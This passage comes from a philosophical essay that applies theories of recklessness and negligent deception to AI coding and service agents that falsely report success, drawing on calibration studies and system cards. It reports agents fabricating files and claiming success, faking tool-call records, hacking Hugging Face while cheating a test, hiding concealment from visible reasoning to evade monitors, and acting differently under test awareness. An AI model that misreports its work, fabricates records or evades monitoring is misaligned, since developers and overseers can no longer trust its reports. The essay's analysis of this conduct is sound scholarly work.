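All three models greatly overestimated the chance that their finished work had succeeded. If an agent is 77% sure that it has succeeded, we put its 0.23 credence in failure into Alexander and Ferzan's formula, even if agents like it fail 78% of the time. By these averages, a typical false report of success is much closer to that of the payment agent that was 5% sure of failure than to that of the one that was 99% sure.

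Looking for bugs made the models less confident, but not always better at telling good work from bad. In one task, an ordinary review gave a plausible one-line change an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting review found that a later step would discard the new information and gave the change a 25% chance, and the change did fail. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount for good and bad work, so it had only become more pessimistic. The other two models lowered their estimates more for failed work, although with only 100 tasks this could be chance.

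In the example, the bug-hunting reviewer reached 25% by finding something the ordinary reviewer hadn't found, so the 25% doesn't show what the model thought all along. If an agent never looked for bugs, we should judge its report by the ordinary reviewer's 85%.

The main weakness of these figures for our purposes is that the estimates came from separate copies of the model. A copy that reviews a finished repair hasn't done the work, and the agent that did may know, for instance, that it gave up on a difficult step. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked the agents doing the work. Ten models gave an estimate after every action on a set of programming tasks, and again after submitting an answer. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Kaddour and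 colleagues, by contrast, found that copies of Claude Opus 4.5 lost confidence in an attempt while watching it. The models and tasks were different, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that the agent doing the work shared an observer's doubts.

People's credences guide their choices, so a stated percentage that didn't guide a model's choices would be a poor candidate for a credence. Barkan and colleagues tested whether models act on their estimates by offering them a series of nine programming contracts. A model that accepted a contract gained $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed, and the researchers chose the contracts so that the model could complete about half of them. The models' decisions were roughly what we would expect from someone who believed the stated estimates and wanted to do well. The models did badly mainly because their estimates were too high.

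This is the best evidence so far that something in these models works the way confidence does in people, which the payment example had to assume. It isn't conclusive, because the models gave their estimates alongside their decisions and may just have been making the two consistent. Also, after some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, but its stated chances of success fell much less. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion. It could also mean that the model was acting on less confidence than it stated, in which case its stated estimate would make it look less culpable than it was.

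Researchers can train agents to better estimate their chances of success. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a small model state at every step how likely it was to complete the whole task, and rewarded it using the quadratic score. Before training, the model's stated confidence was barely better than chance at distinguishing successful attempts from failures. Its token entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probabilities over possible next words, was a better predictor. So the model's next-word probabilities contained some information about likely failure that was missing from its stated confidence.

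It would be a stretch to call that information a belief, because a model might spread its probabilities widely when there are many good ways to phrase the next sentence. After the model was trained on recorded attempts, its stated confidence became the better predictor in all three of Hathidara's environments, and the model succeeded about 4.3 times as often as average in the steps where it was most confident. In two of the three environments, however, Hathidara could predict success at least as well from the number of steps taken and the length of the output. The trained agent was also better at recognising tasks that it would fail than at distinguishing a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. The payment agents need the second ability, because they have to judge one particular repair.

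If this kind of training works for larger agents, we'll be able to compare their reports with their estimates directly. If an agent recorded a 30% chance of success and then wrote "The bug is fixed", it would be hard to argue that the agent hadn't noticed the risk.

### Reasoning text and internal activity

Many models write out their reasoning before they reply, and a line such as "this probably didn't work" is good evidence that the agent had doubts. The absence of such a line is much weaker evidence that it had none. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes tests in which researchers examined the model's internal activity while it broke rules. They regularly found representations of rule-breaking and concealment, even when the model's written reasoning gave no sign of either.

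Written reasoning may also be getting less reliable. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models and could manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

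Examining a model's internal activity could help when an agent has records but doesn't use them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's procedure for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator first uses interpretability tools to examine what was happening inside the model during a task. A judge then scores the evidence for a particular internal state from 1 to 10. Scores of 2 to 5 mean the evidence is weak, or the state is present but unconnected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects the state to a specific choice.

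Anthropic used this scale to measure whether the model treated its situation as a test. Researchers could use it the same way to look for an internal state corresponding to "my repair has failed" and check whether that state affected what the agent wrote. This would be better evidence that the agent had taken the failure into account than a transcript is. It still wouldn't give us the agent's credence, since a score of 8 for the strength of the evidence doesn't mean the agent was 80% confident that its repair had failed.

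Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more for test awareness in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts. An agent that thinks it is being tested may think that nobody will rely on its report. On the risk-based view, it would then deserve little blame even for saying something it knew to be false. Smyth and colleagues kept their instructions neutral to make agents less likely to suspect a test, but they couldn't rule out that some did. This is much less of a worry for the reports that Yang and colleagues studied, which agents wrote for developers who were using the code.

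### Agents that probably knew

The best evidence that some agents believed they had failed comes from Guo and colleagues' impossible tasks. When asked for a document that didn't exist, agents wrote a fake version in an average of 45% of runs. An agent that wrote a document itself could hardly believe that it had downloaded it. In their reasoning, agents often recognised the obstacle and then decided to make something up. One reasoned, "It seems the file can not be found on the internet," created the file, and told the user that both of its tasks had finished successfully. An agent like this is in much the same position as the payment agent that was 99% sure its repair had failed.

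The effects of small changes to the task also suggest that many agents recognised failures they did not report. An explicit instruction to be honest reduced the rate of unreported failures from 83.3% to 50% for one model, Kimi K2. In another experiment, giving agents a tool for reporting failure reduced the rate from 92.5% to 25% when the reading tool was broken. An agent can report a failure only if it can recognise one. The error was visible both with and without the new tool, so many of the agents that did not report it had probably recognised it too, although the tool may also have prompted some agents to pay more attention to the error.

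Not all of Guo and colleagues' tasks support this conclusion. In one, agents could open the file but it lacked the information they needed, and in 76.4% of runs they answered without saying the information was missing. Some of those agents may have thought the file supported their answer.

Some agents have even faked the records. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls, which are records of actions such as running a command. An agent that fakes the record of an action presumably knows it didn't take that action. The incident was extreme, but it shows that comparing reports with records works only if the agent can't alter the records.

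In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.1 follows instructions to assert claims it knows are false more often than the company's recent models do. This makes it more plausible that an agent would knowingly send a false report, but an agent that is told to say something false has a different reason for doing so than one that writes "fixed" unprompted.

### Agents that were confident and wrong

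When an agent wrongly reports that code works, sincere error is the more likely explanation. The averages from Kaddour and colleagues and from Barkan and colleagues suggest this, as do many of Yang and colleagues' cases. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and wrote "Done." It had uploaded the changes to the wrong place, so it hadn't done what the developer asked. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" because a health check had succeeded, but the check had been of the previous version. Both agents had real evidence of success, but for something slightly different from what they reported.

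Other models find false reports convincing too. Advani gave five models transcripts of the customer-service conversations and asked whether the agent had completed its task. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65 at distinguishing false claims of success from real successes, whatever instructions Advani gave them. They tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done. A simple program that counted words and phrases scored 0.83, so the transcripts contained signs of failure that the models used poorly. If a transcript persuades other models so easily, it might also persuade the agent that produced it.

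In Advani's data, agents helping customers with telecom problems falsely claimed success in 3% of their failures, compared with 45% for airline bookings and 47% for retail orders. The simulated telecom customers could check whether the problem had gone away. They may have told the agent when a fix hadn't worked, which corrected its mistake before it could report success. That would suggest that most of the false claims in the other settings were sincere. Or the agents may have avoided claims that a customer could immediately disprove, which would suggest that in the other settings they knew more than they admitted. Advani's figures fit both explanations, and the telecom tasks may have differed in other relevant ways.

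Whether an agent deserves any blame for a false report that it confidently believes is a separate question, and a controversial one for the risk-based view.

### Agents that doubted

Real cases like the payment agent that was 70% sure of failure are the hardest to identify, because an agent's doubt may not show up in the records. In a case from Yang and colleagues that comes close, an agent was investigating why an audio player made no sound. A subagent suggested that one component *might* not be receiving any audio. In its final report, the agent stated flatly that the component produces a stream that "doesn't carry audio data", although nothing it had observed singled out that component as the cause. The subagent's uncertain suggestion was in the agent's context, but the agent may have become convinced of the explanation before it wrote the report.

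*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises a review, included in Anthropic's June system card, of 886 sessions from the company's own use of Claude Mythos 5. The recurring failures included skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. This closely resembles the conduct in the payment example. If the model regarded these claims as guesses, it had doubts that it didn't report. But a reviewer who knows how a session ended may call a claim a guess even if the model was quite sure of it at the time.

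Advani found that Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the customer-service agent with the highest rate of false success, claimed success in 79% of its failures. Its written reasoning tended to rationalise the claim that it had finished instead of checking it. We usually think people rationalise when they have some doubt to overcome, so this might be a sign of doubt, but a model might equally reason this way when it is already convinced.

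Stated estimates give a rough idea of how common doubt could be. In Kaddour and colleagues' ordinary reviews, the models gave failed work at least a 70% chance of success in 72% of cases. They were less confident in the other 28%. If the working agents felt the same way, a sizeable minority of flat claims of success would have concealed real doubt. The figure doesn't show how many of those less confident estimates were below 50%, as the 0.7 agent's would be.

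Researchers have mostly measured reports and estimates separately. Smyth and colleagues recorded what agents claimed without questioning them afterwards, while Kaddour and colleagues collected estimates from models that weren't reporting to a user. A better experiment would collect both from the same agent in the same run. After the agent finished a repair but before it wrote its report, researchers could offer it a bet, like Barkan and colleagues' contracts, on whether the repair would pass a hidden test. They would also need runs without the bet, since offering it might change the report.

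An agent that turned down an even bet on its own repair and then wrote "The bug is fixed" would closely match the 0.7 agent. It might have refused because it dislikes risk, so the researchers should vary the odds. An agent that accepted only when it could win more than twice what it could lose would be acting as if it thought there was about a 70% chance the repair had failed.

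## False reports by agents that did not notice the risk

Some agents are almost certain that their repair worked, because nothing has made them doubt it. If such an agent writes "The bug is fixed" and the bug remains, its culpability is zero under Alexander and Ferzan's formula. The agent believed it was imposing no risk, so it needed no reason to justify one, however carelessly it formed that belief. The law of deceit would also excuse the agent, because it requires only that speakers honestly believe what they say. Models in experiments have usually been far more confident in their finished work than its success rate justified, so the theory could excuse a large share of false reports.

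### Why an unnoticed risk might not count

Alexander and Ferzan defend this result with the original version of their dinner-party story. Sam and Ruth start running a bath for their small child, then go downstairs to greet their guests. They know the child will be in danger if they don't come back, but they correctly believe they have plenty of time. They become so absorbed in making a good impression that they forget the child, with tragic results. Alexander and Ferzan say that going downstairs was perhaps no riskier than leaving a child with a sitter, and that once Sam and Ruth had forgotten, they could not make themselves remember.

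The argument relies on the principle that people can't be obliged to do what they are unable to do. To look for a risk, someone needs a reason to look that they are aware of at the time. Sam and Ruth had no such "internal reason" while talking to their guests. Likewise, nothing the confident agent was thinking about gave it a reason to run the test.

Alexander and Ferzan also think we have no principled way to say what someone *should* have noticed. Suppose we ask what a reasonable agent would have believed about the repair. If the reasonable agent knows all the relevant facts, it knows that the bug remains, and every false report is culpable. If it has only the actual agent's beliefs, it is just as confident that the repair worked, and no unnoticed risk is ever culpable. They think any choice between these two extremes would be arbitrary.

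Simons thinks this overlooks the ordinary meaning of "reasonable". A reasonable person has the defendant's actual beliefs, plus the powers of perception, inference and investigation that the community fairly expects. A man who makes sexual advances without paying attention to whether the woman consents at least knows he is making them, and that should prompt him to find out. Similarly, the payment agent knows that it changed code that moves money and that it never ran the code. Alexander and Ferzan themselves use a reasonable person when they ask how far someone's weighing of risks and reasons fell short. They don't explain why the idea is usable there but arbitrary when judging someone who didn't notice a risk.

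Simons changes the story to show a further problem with the argument from control. This time Sam and Ruth remember the child but assure each other that they would hear a splash, a terrible inference they make because they want to stay with their guests. They didn't consciously choose to reason badly, so Alexander and Ferzan apparently have to excuse them too. Etienne raises the same issue when she asks whether we are responsible for the quality of our deliberations. An agent that sees a health check succeed, and doesn't ask which version of the program it checked, makes the same kind of mistake as Sam and Ruth.

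Simons prefers to argue about capacity. He sees no principled reason to say that people can never be culpable for missing a risk they could easily have noticed by paying a little more attention. Capacity is easier to test in agents than in people, because researchers can return an agent to the moment before its report and prompt it to look more closely. For example, the model that Kaddour and colleagues told to look for bugs was clearly able to find a flaw that an ordinary review had missed.

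Alexander and Ferzan could reply that the researchers' instruction gave the agent a reason to look, which it lacked while working. This reply is fair when an agent needs detailed guidance, but much weaker when "Anything else?" would have been enough, since the agent's knowledge that it hadn't run the code should have prompted it at least as strongly as that question.

Simons still accepts in *Punishment and Blame* that knowingly taking a substantial risk of killing someone is usually more culpable than creating the same risk inadvertently. He also doesn't want criminal law to punish every careless slip.

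### Belief, evidence and fact

Alexander and Ferzan use the actor's own estimate of risk partly because they distrust the alternatives. Someone who knew everything would know whether each harm was going to happen, so its probability would be either zero or one. But a reviewer of their book points out two other kinds of probability. Physical probabilities, such as the chance that a radium atom will decay within a certain time, are features of the world. Epistemic probabilities measure how strongly the evidence supports a claim, regardless of what anyone believes. The reviewer proposes that we still compare risks with reasons, but use one of these probabilities instead of the actor's estimate.

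So far, the 0.05 agent has had fair grounds for its confidence. Suppose instead that 20% of its repairs fail, and that its records for this one include a warning that a second copy of the charging routine is still active. Taken together, its evidence supports a 60% chance of failure, but the agent is still 95% sure of success. If the double charges would cost the developer 100, as before, the expected loss depends heavily on which probability we use:

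| Source of the probability | Chance of failure | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's credence | 5% | 5 |
| The failure rate of all its repairs | 20% | 20 |
| The evidence in its records | 60% | 60 |
| The facts, since the bug remains | 100% | 100 |

Judged by the agent's evidence, its report is nearly as bad as the 0.7 agent's, which carried an expected loss of 70. A perfectly reliable test was worth 60, so the burden of 10 doesn't justify skipping a test. The noon deadline doesn't justify the report either, because it justified writing "fixed" only if the chance of failure was below about 47%. The expected epistemic damage changes too. Given its credence, the agent expected to make the developer's belief more accurate by 0.20 on the quadratic score, but given its evidence, it should have expected to make that belief less accurate by 0.29.

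To use a frequency, as in the second row, we have to decide which group of repairs to count. The agent's repairs to payment code might fail more often than its repairs in general, and those that follow a warning might fail more often still. Using the evidence in the third row avoids that choice but requires judgment. Two careful reviewers might put the figure at 50% and 70%, though both are far above 5%.

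The reviewer also gives an example of a woman who sticks pins into a voodoo doll, believing that this may kill her enemy. On Alexander and Ferzan's view, she is culpable for risking a death, which the reviewer thinks is the wrong result. But the reviewer's reasoning would also excuse some liars. Suppose an agent's evidence supports only a 5% chance that its repair failed, but the agent has somehow become 99% sure that it did. It writes "The bug is fixed" anyway, to close the task. On a purely objective standard, the agent has done almost nothing wrong, even though it told the developer something it firmly believed was false.

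It therefore seems better to add the evidence to the agent's belief than to substitute one for the other. Let b be the agent's credence that the repair failed and e the probability its evidence supported. When e is higher than b, we could measure the risk as

b + w(e − b),

where w is between 0 and 1. Alexander and Ferzan would set w at 0, while setting it at 1 would treat unnoticed risks as seriously as noticed ones. If w is one half, the agent in the table has an adjusted risk of 32.5%, and its report is about a third as bad as the 0.99 agent's lie. The value of w is invented, but Simons's emphasis on capacity suggests how it should vary. It should be close to 0 if the agent could hardly have understood the warning, and higher if the warning was plain and appeared just before the agent wrote its report.

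### Opaque recklessness

Some agents may have only a vague sense that something is wrong, which falls between estimating a risk and noticing nothing. Ferzan examined the human version of this in *Opaque Recklessness* (2001). She argued that people who know an act is "risky" or "dangerous", but don't think through why, are still culpable, because they know enough to decide against it. She also worried that the law might treat them like people who had fully recognised the risk, and so as more culpable than they are.

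Simons compares the driver who runs a red light, vaguely sensing danger, with one who looks away from the motorway for a couple of seconds to change a CD. Either driver would have seen the danger at once if they had stopped to think, but the second seems merely negligent. Alexander and Ferzan can say that only the first driver thought "this is dangerous", so only she took the danger into account when she chose to act. Simons answers that the second driver may feel uneasy too, while the first may be thinking only that she is breaking a rule.

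Applying this distinction to an agent requires inferring what it noticed from its records. Suppose they contain the line "warning: duplicate charge handler still active", but the agent's report omits the warning. If the agent's next note was "this is a bit hacky, but moving on", it looks opaquely reckless. If it changed its command so that the warning no longer appeared, it probably registered the warning, even if it wrote nothing about it. If it carried on exactly as before, it is more like the driver with the CD, or a driver who never saw the sign.

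Questioning the agent afterwards won't show whether it had noticed the warning during the task. An agent that had noticed it and an agent considering it for the first time could both answer that customers might pay twice. Researchers could instead test whether the warning affected what the agent did before it was questioned, by running the task many times and deleting the warning from half the runs. If the agent made a backup in 60% of the runs with the warning and 10% of the runs without it, the warning was affecting its behavior, whether or not it said so. This would show how the agent tends to behave, but not whether the warning affected it in the run that produced the false report. It also wouldn't show what the agent took the warning to mean. If the agent thought the warning was about duplicate lines in a log file, it believed it was risking a loss of perhaps 5, not 100.

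Other agents notice a risk and then forget it. On long tasks, an agent may replace the early part of its transcript with a short summary, and the summary can leave out a doubt. Alexander and Ferzan discuss a driver who notices on his way home that his brakes are soft. He knows that he will probably forget by morning, so he resolves to write himself a note. If he then decides not to write it, he may be reckless at that moment, even if he remembers the next day. By the same reasoning, an agent that leaves "not tested" out of its summary, knowing that it will then forget, is culpable when it writes the summary. Its later report does not add to its culpability, because by then it is sincerely confident.

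Alexander and Ferzan excuse the driver if news of a family emergency makes him forget the note. Simons points out that they must also excuse him if the distraction is a phone call about a bank robbery he is planning, since either way he is no longer thinking about the brakes. Most of us would judge the two cases differently, which is hard to explain if culpability depends only on the risks a person notices.

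### What "conscious" could mean for an agent

Being conscious of a risk could mean having a felt experience of it, as when someone lies awake worrying about their brakes, or having information about it that guides one's actions. Whether any AI system has felt experience is an open question. Awareness that guides action is easier to study, since researchers can measure it by offering agents bets or deleting warnings from their records.

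Alexander and Ferzan's argument seems to depend only on the second kind. They require awareness because people can't choose to avoid a risk they have no information about, and information can guide a choice without any feeling. We don't always require felt awareness from people either. Simons imagines a murderer who plans a killing and feels only excitement and power as he pulls the trigger. He isn't thinking about the victim's death at that moment, but he still shouldn't be acquitted.

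*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) gives the most detailed functional account of an AI's guilty mind. It begins with the Random Darknet Shopper, an art project that received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend in an online marketplace. The Shopper bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and the Swiss police seized it. Abbott and Sarch suggest that a court could decide what such a system knows from its dispositions. The system might know a fact if it acts as though the fact were true, would say when asked that the fact is practically certain, and would change its plans if it learned otherwise. A court could test for recklessness similarly, by looking for awareness of a substantial risk.

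This test could reveal doubts that an agent never stated. If an agent writes "The bug is fixed" but avoids the repaired routine in its next task, it is acting as though the repair may have failed, whereas an agent that builds its next feature on the routine is acting as though the repair worked.

Abbott and Sarch think an AI system could be culpable, despite the objection that no machine can weigh reasons. Their account of culpability is much like that of Alexander and Ferzan, whom they cite. Abbott and Sarch describe a corporation that learns from its employees that its waste is seeping into a town's drinking water. If it changes nothing, it shows insufficient regard for the town, even though a corporation has no feelings. They think an AI system could also show insufficient regard if its designers built it to take account of people's interests and it then acted as though those interests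 didn't matter.

Using information about a risk may not be enough to make an agent culpable. A spam filter does this when it calculates a 10% chance that a message is genuine and deletes it anyway, but nobody thinks the filter deserves blame. A language-model agent can do much more, such as discussing the developer's interests and changing course when someone objects, but these abilities may not make it culpable either. When we blame people for showing too little concern, we assume that they are capable of concern. Darla's affection for Abe didn't excuse her, but she could at least care whether he lived. If an agent can't care about anyone, "insufficient concern" may only describe its behaviour.

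Abbott and Sarch don't try to answer this objection. They are writing about legal culpability, which they think can differ from moral blameworthiness for practical reasons. They also assume that AI systems are not conscious and have no interests, so punishing one more than it deserved would not be unfair to it. That assumption fits awkwardly with Alexander and Ferzan's theory, which is entirely about what people deserve. If no punishment could be more than an agent deserves, it is hard to see what it would mean for the agent to deserve any.

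The functional reading is therefore enough to compare reports, because we can use it to say that one agent acted on information about a greater risk than another did, or for a worse reason. It doesn't show that either agent deserves blame in the sense that Sam and Ruth might.

Abbott and Sarch conclude that the law shouldn't punish AI, because doing so would require radical legal changes and might suggest that AI systems are actors on a par with human beings. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability.

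### Judging agents without asking what they believed

We could avoid the problem of machine awareness by using a standard that doesn't depend on awareness. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that AI programs, at least those available at the time, don't have intentions the way humans do. They propose that the law presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, they would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program behaved reasonably.

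They compare a language model that makes a false and defamatory statement to a defective product rather than a careless journalist. For the payment report, the question would be whether the company tested how often its agent claims unverified success, and whether it could reasonably have done more to prevent this. A notice that the agent makes mistakes would not excuse a poor design, and a company could not lower its duty of care by replacing a human contractor with an agent.

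Ayres and Balkin think the best justification for judging people by their actual states of mind is that it protects liberty, including the freedom to speak without fear of liability for honest mistakes. AI programs have no liberty to protect and don't censor themselves out of fear. This is a good argument about liability, but it doesn't address Alexander and Ferzan's reason for looking at beliefs, which is that people deserve blame only for the risks they choose to take. That reason doesn't apply to agents either if they can't deserve anything, but it still has to be answered if they can.

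In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) take a middle position. They propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, citing experiments in which agents persisted in their goals and formed their own strategies. An agent could then count as acting intentionally under one rule without becoming a legal person.

Contract law often ignores hidden states of mind even when the speaker is human. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) discusses a 1907 case in which an employee said he would leave unless the company renewed his contract. The president told him, "go ahead, you're all right", and later denied having meant to renew it. The court held the company to the renewal because a reasonable person could have understood the president's words as a promise. Rane compares this with a Canadian tribunal's decision that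 an airline was liable for false information from its chatbot. On this approach, the word "fixed" in an agent's report means whatever a reasonable developer would take it to mean. That protects people who rely on the report, but it doesn't determine how much the agent is to blame.

### Careless deception and the reward for not looking

Even if the confident agent did not choose to impose a risk, it may still have wronged the developer. Shiffrin (2019), in *Learning About Deception From Lawyers*, notes that several areas of law recognise negligent deception, while philosophers have focused on deception as a kind of manipulation. She argues that negligently deceiving someone may be wrong even when intentionally deceiving them about the same information would be permissible. For instance, a friend might be allowed to mislead you about where she will be on Saturday to protect a surprise party.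 But if there is no party and she carelessly tells you the wrong place to meet, you can fairly complain.

For Shiffrin, whether a misunderstanding counts as negligent deception depends partly on how people rely on each other for knowledge, and on when this makes one person responsible for what another believes. A developer who delegates a repair may have only the agent's report to go on, which is a strong reason to hold the agent responsible for the belief its report creates, even when the agent is sure the report is true. Alexander and Ferzan could agree that the agent failed in this responsibility and still deny that it was culpable. But part of the agent's job was to find out whether the repair worked, so not thinking about the risk was part of its failure and does little to excuse it.

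Counting only noticed risks also gives agents an incentive to stop estimating risk. Suppose a company trains an agent with penalties based on the risk the agent believes it is imposing. An agent that estimates a 70% chance of failure and then writes "fixed" receives a penalty of 70, while an agent that writes "fixed" without making an estimate receives none. The agent could also avoid the penalty by running the test or admitting its doubts, but tests take time and admissions may disappoint users, so it is easier not to make an estimate.

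People have a similar incentive. The reviewer who proposed objective probabilities warns that, under Alexander and Ferzan's system, criminals would benefit from convincing themselves that their risks were low. Under the theory, someone who avoids a question because they suspect the answer can still be culpable, since they have already noticed a risk. That reasoning does not cover an agent that lost the habit of estimating risk during training, before it ever saw the payment routine, because the agent never suspected anything or chose to avoid the question.

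The culpable choice may then belong to the people who designed the penalty, if they realised what the agent would learn from it. Courts have sometimes treated an organisation as knowing facts that it culpably prevented itself from learning. Abbott and Sarch suggest a comparable rule for AI that could count a developer's recklessness in designing or testing a system as the system's own. That would close the gap in the law, but it would count the agent as reckless when only its developer was.

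A measure of how intentional an agent is can create the same incentive. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose rating AI systems from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, and using the average to decide how much oversight each system needs. They suggest that developers could reduce a system's foresight by limiting how far ahead it plans, which might be a sensible way to restrict what it can do. But an agent that scored 0 for foresight and 4 for everything else would average 3.2, which is in the second-highest of their five levels. It would still pursue goals persistently and on its own initiative, yet the risk-based view would excuse it for any harm it failed to foresee.

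A company can remove the incentive by basing the penalty on the agent's evidence. In the earlier example, the evidence supported a 60% chance of failure, so the agent would receive a penalty of 60 for an unqualified "fixed" whether or not it had made an estimate. It could reduce the penalty only by testing the repair or telling the developer that it hadn't. The company could also reward accurate estimates, as Hathidara did with the quadratic score. Alexander and Ferzan could accept this without changing their view of blame, because a training penalty only has to improve the agent's reports, not be deserved.
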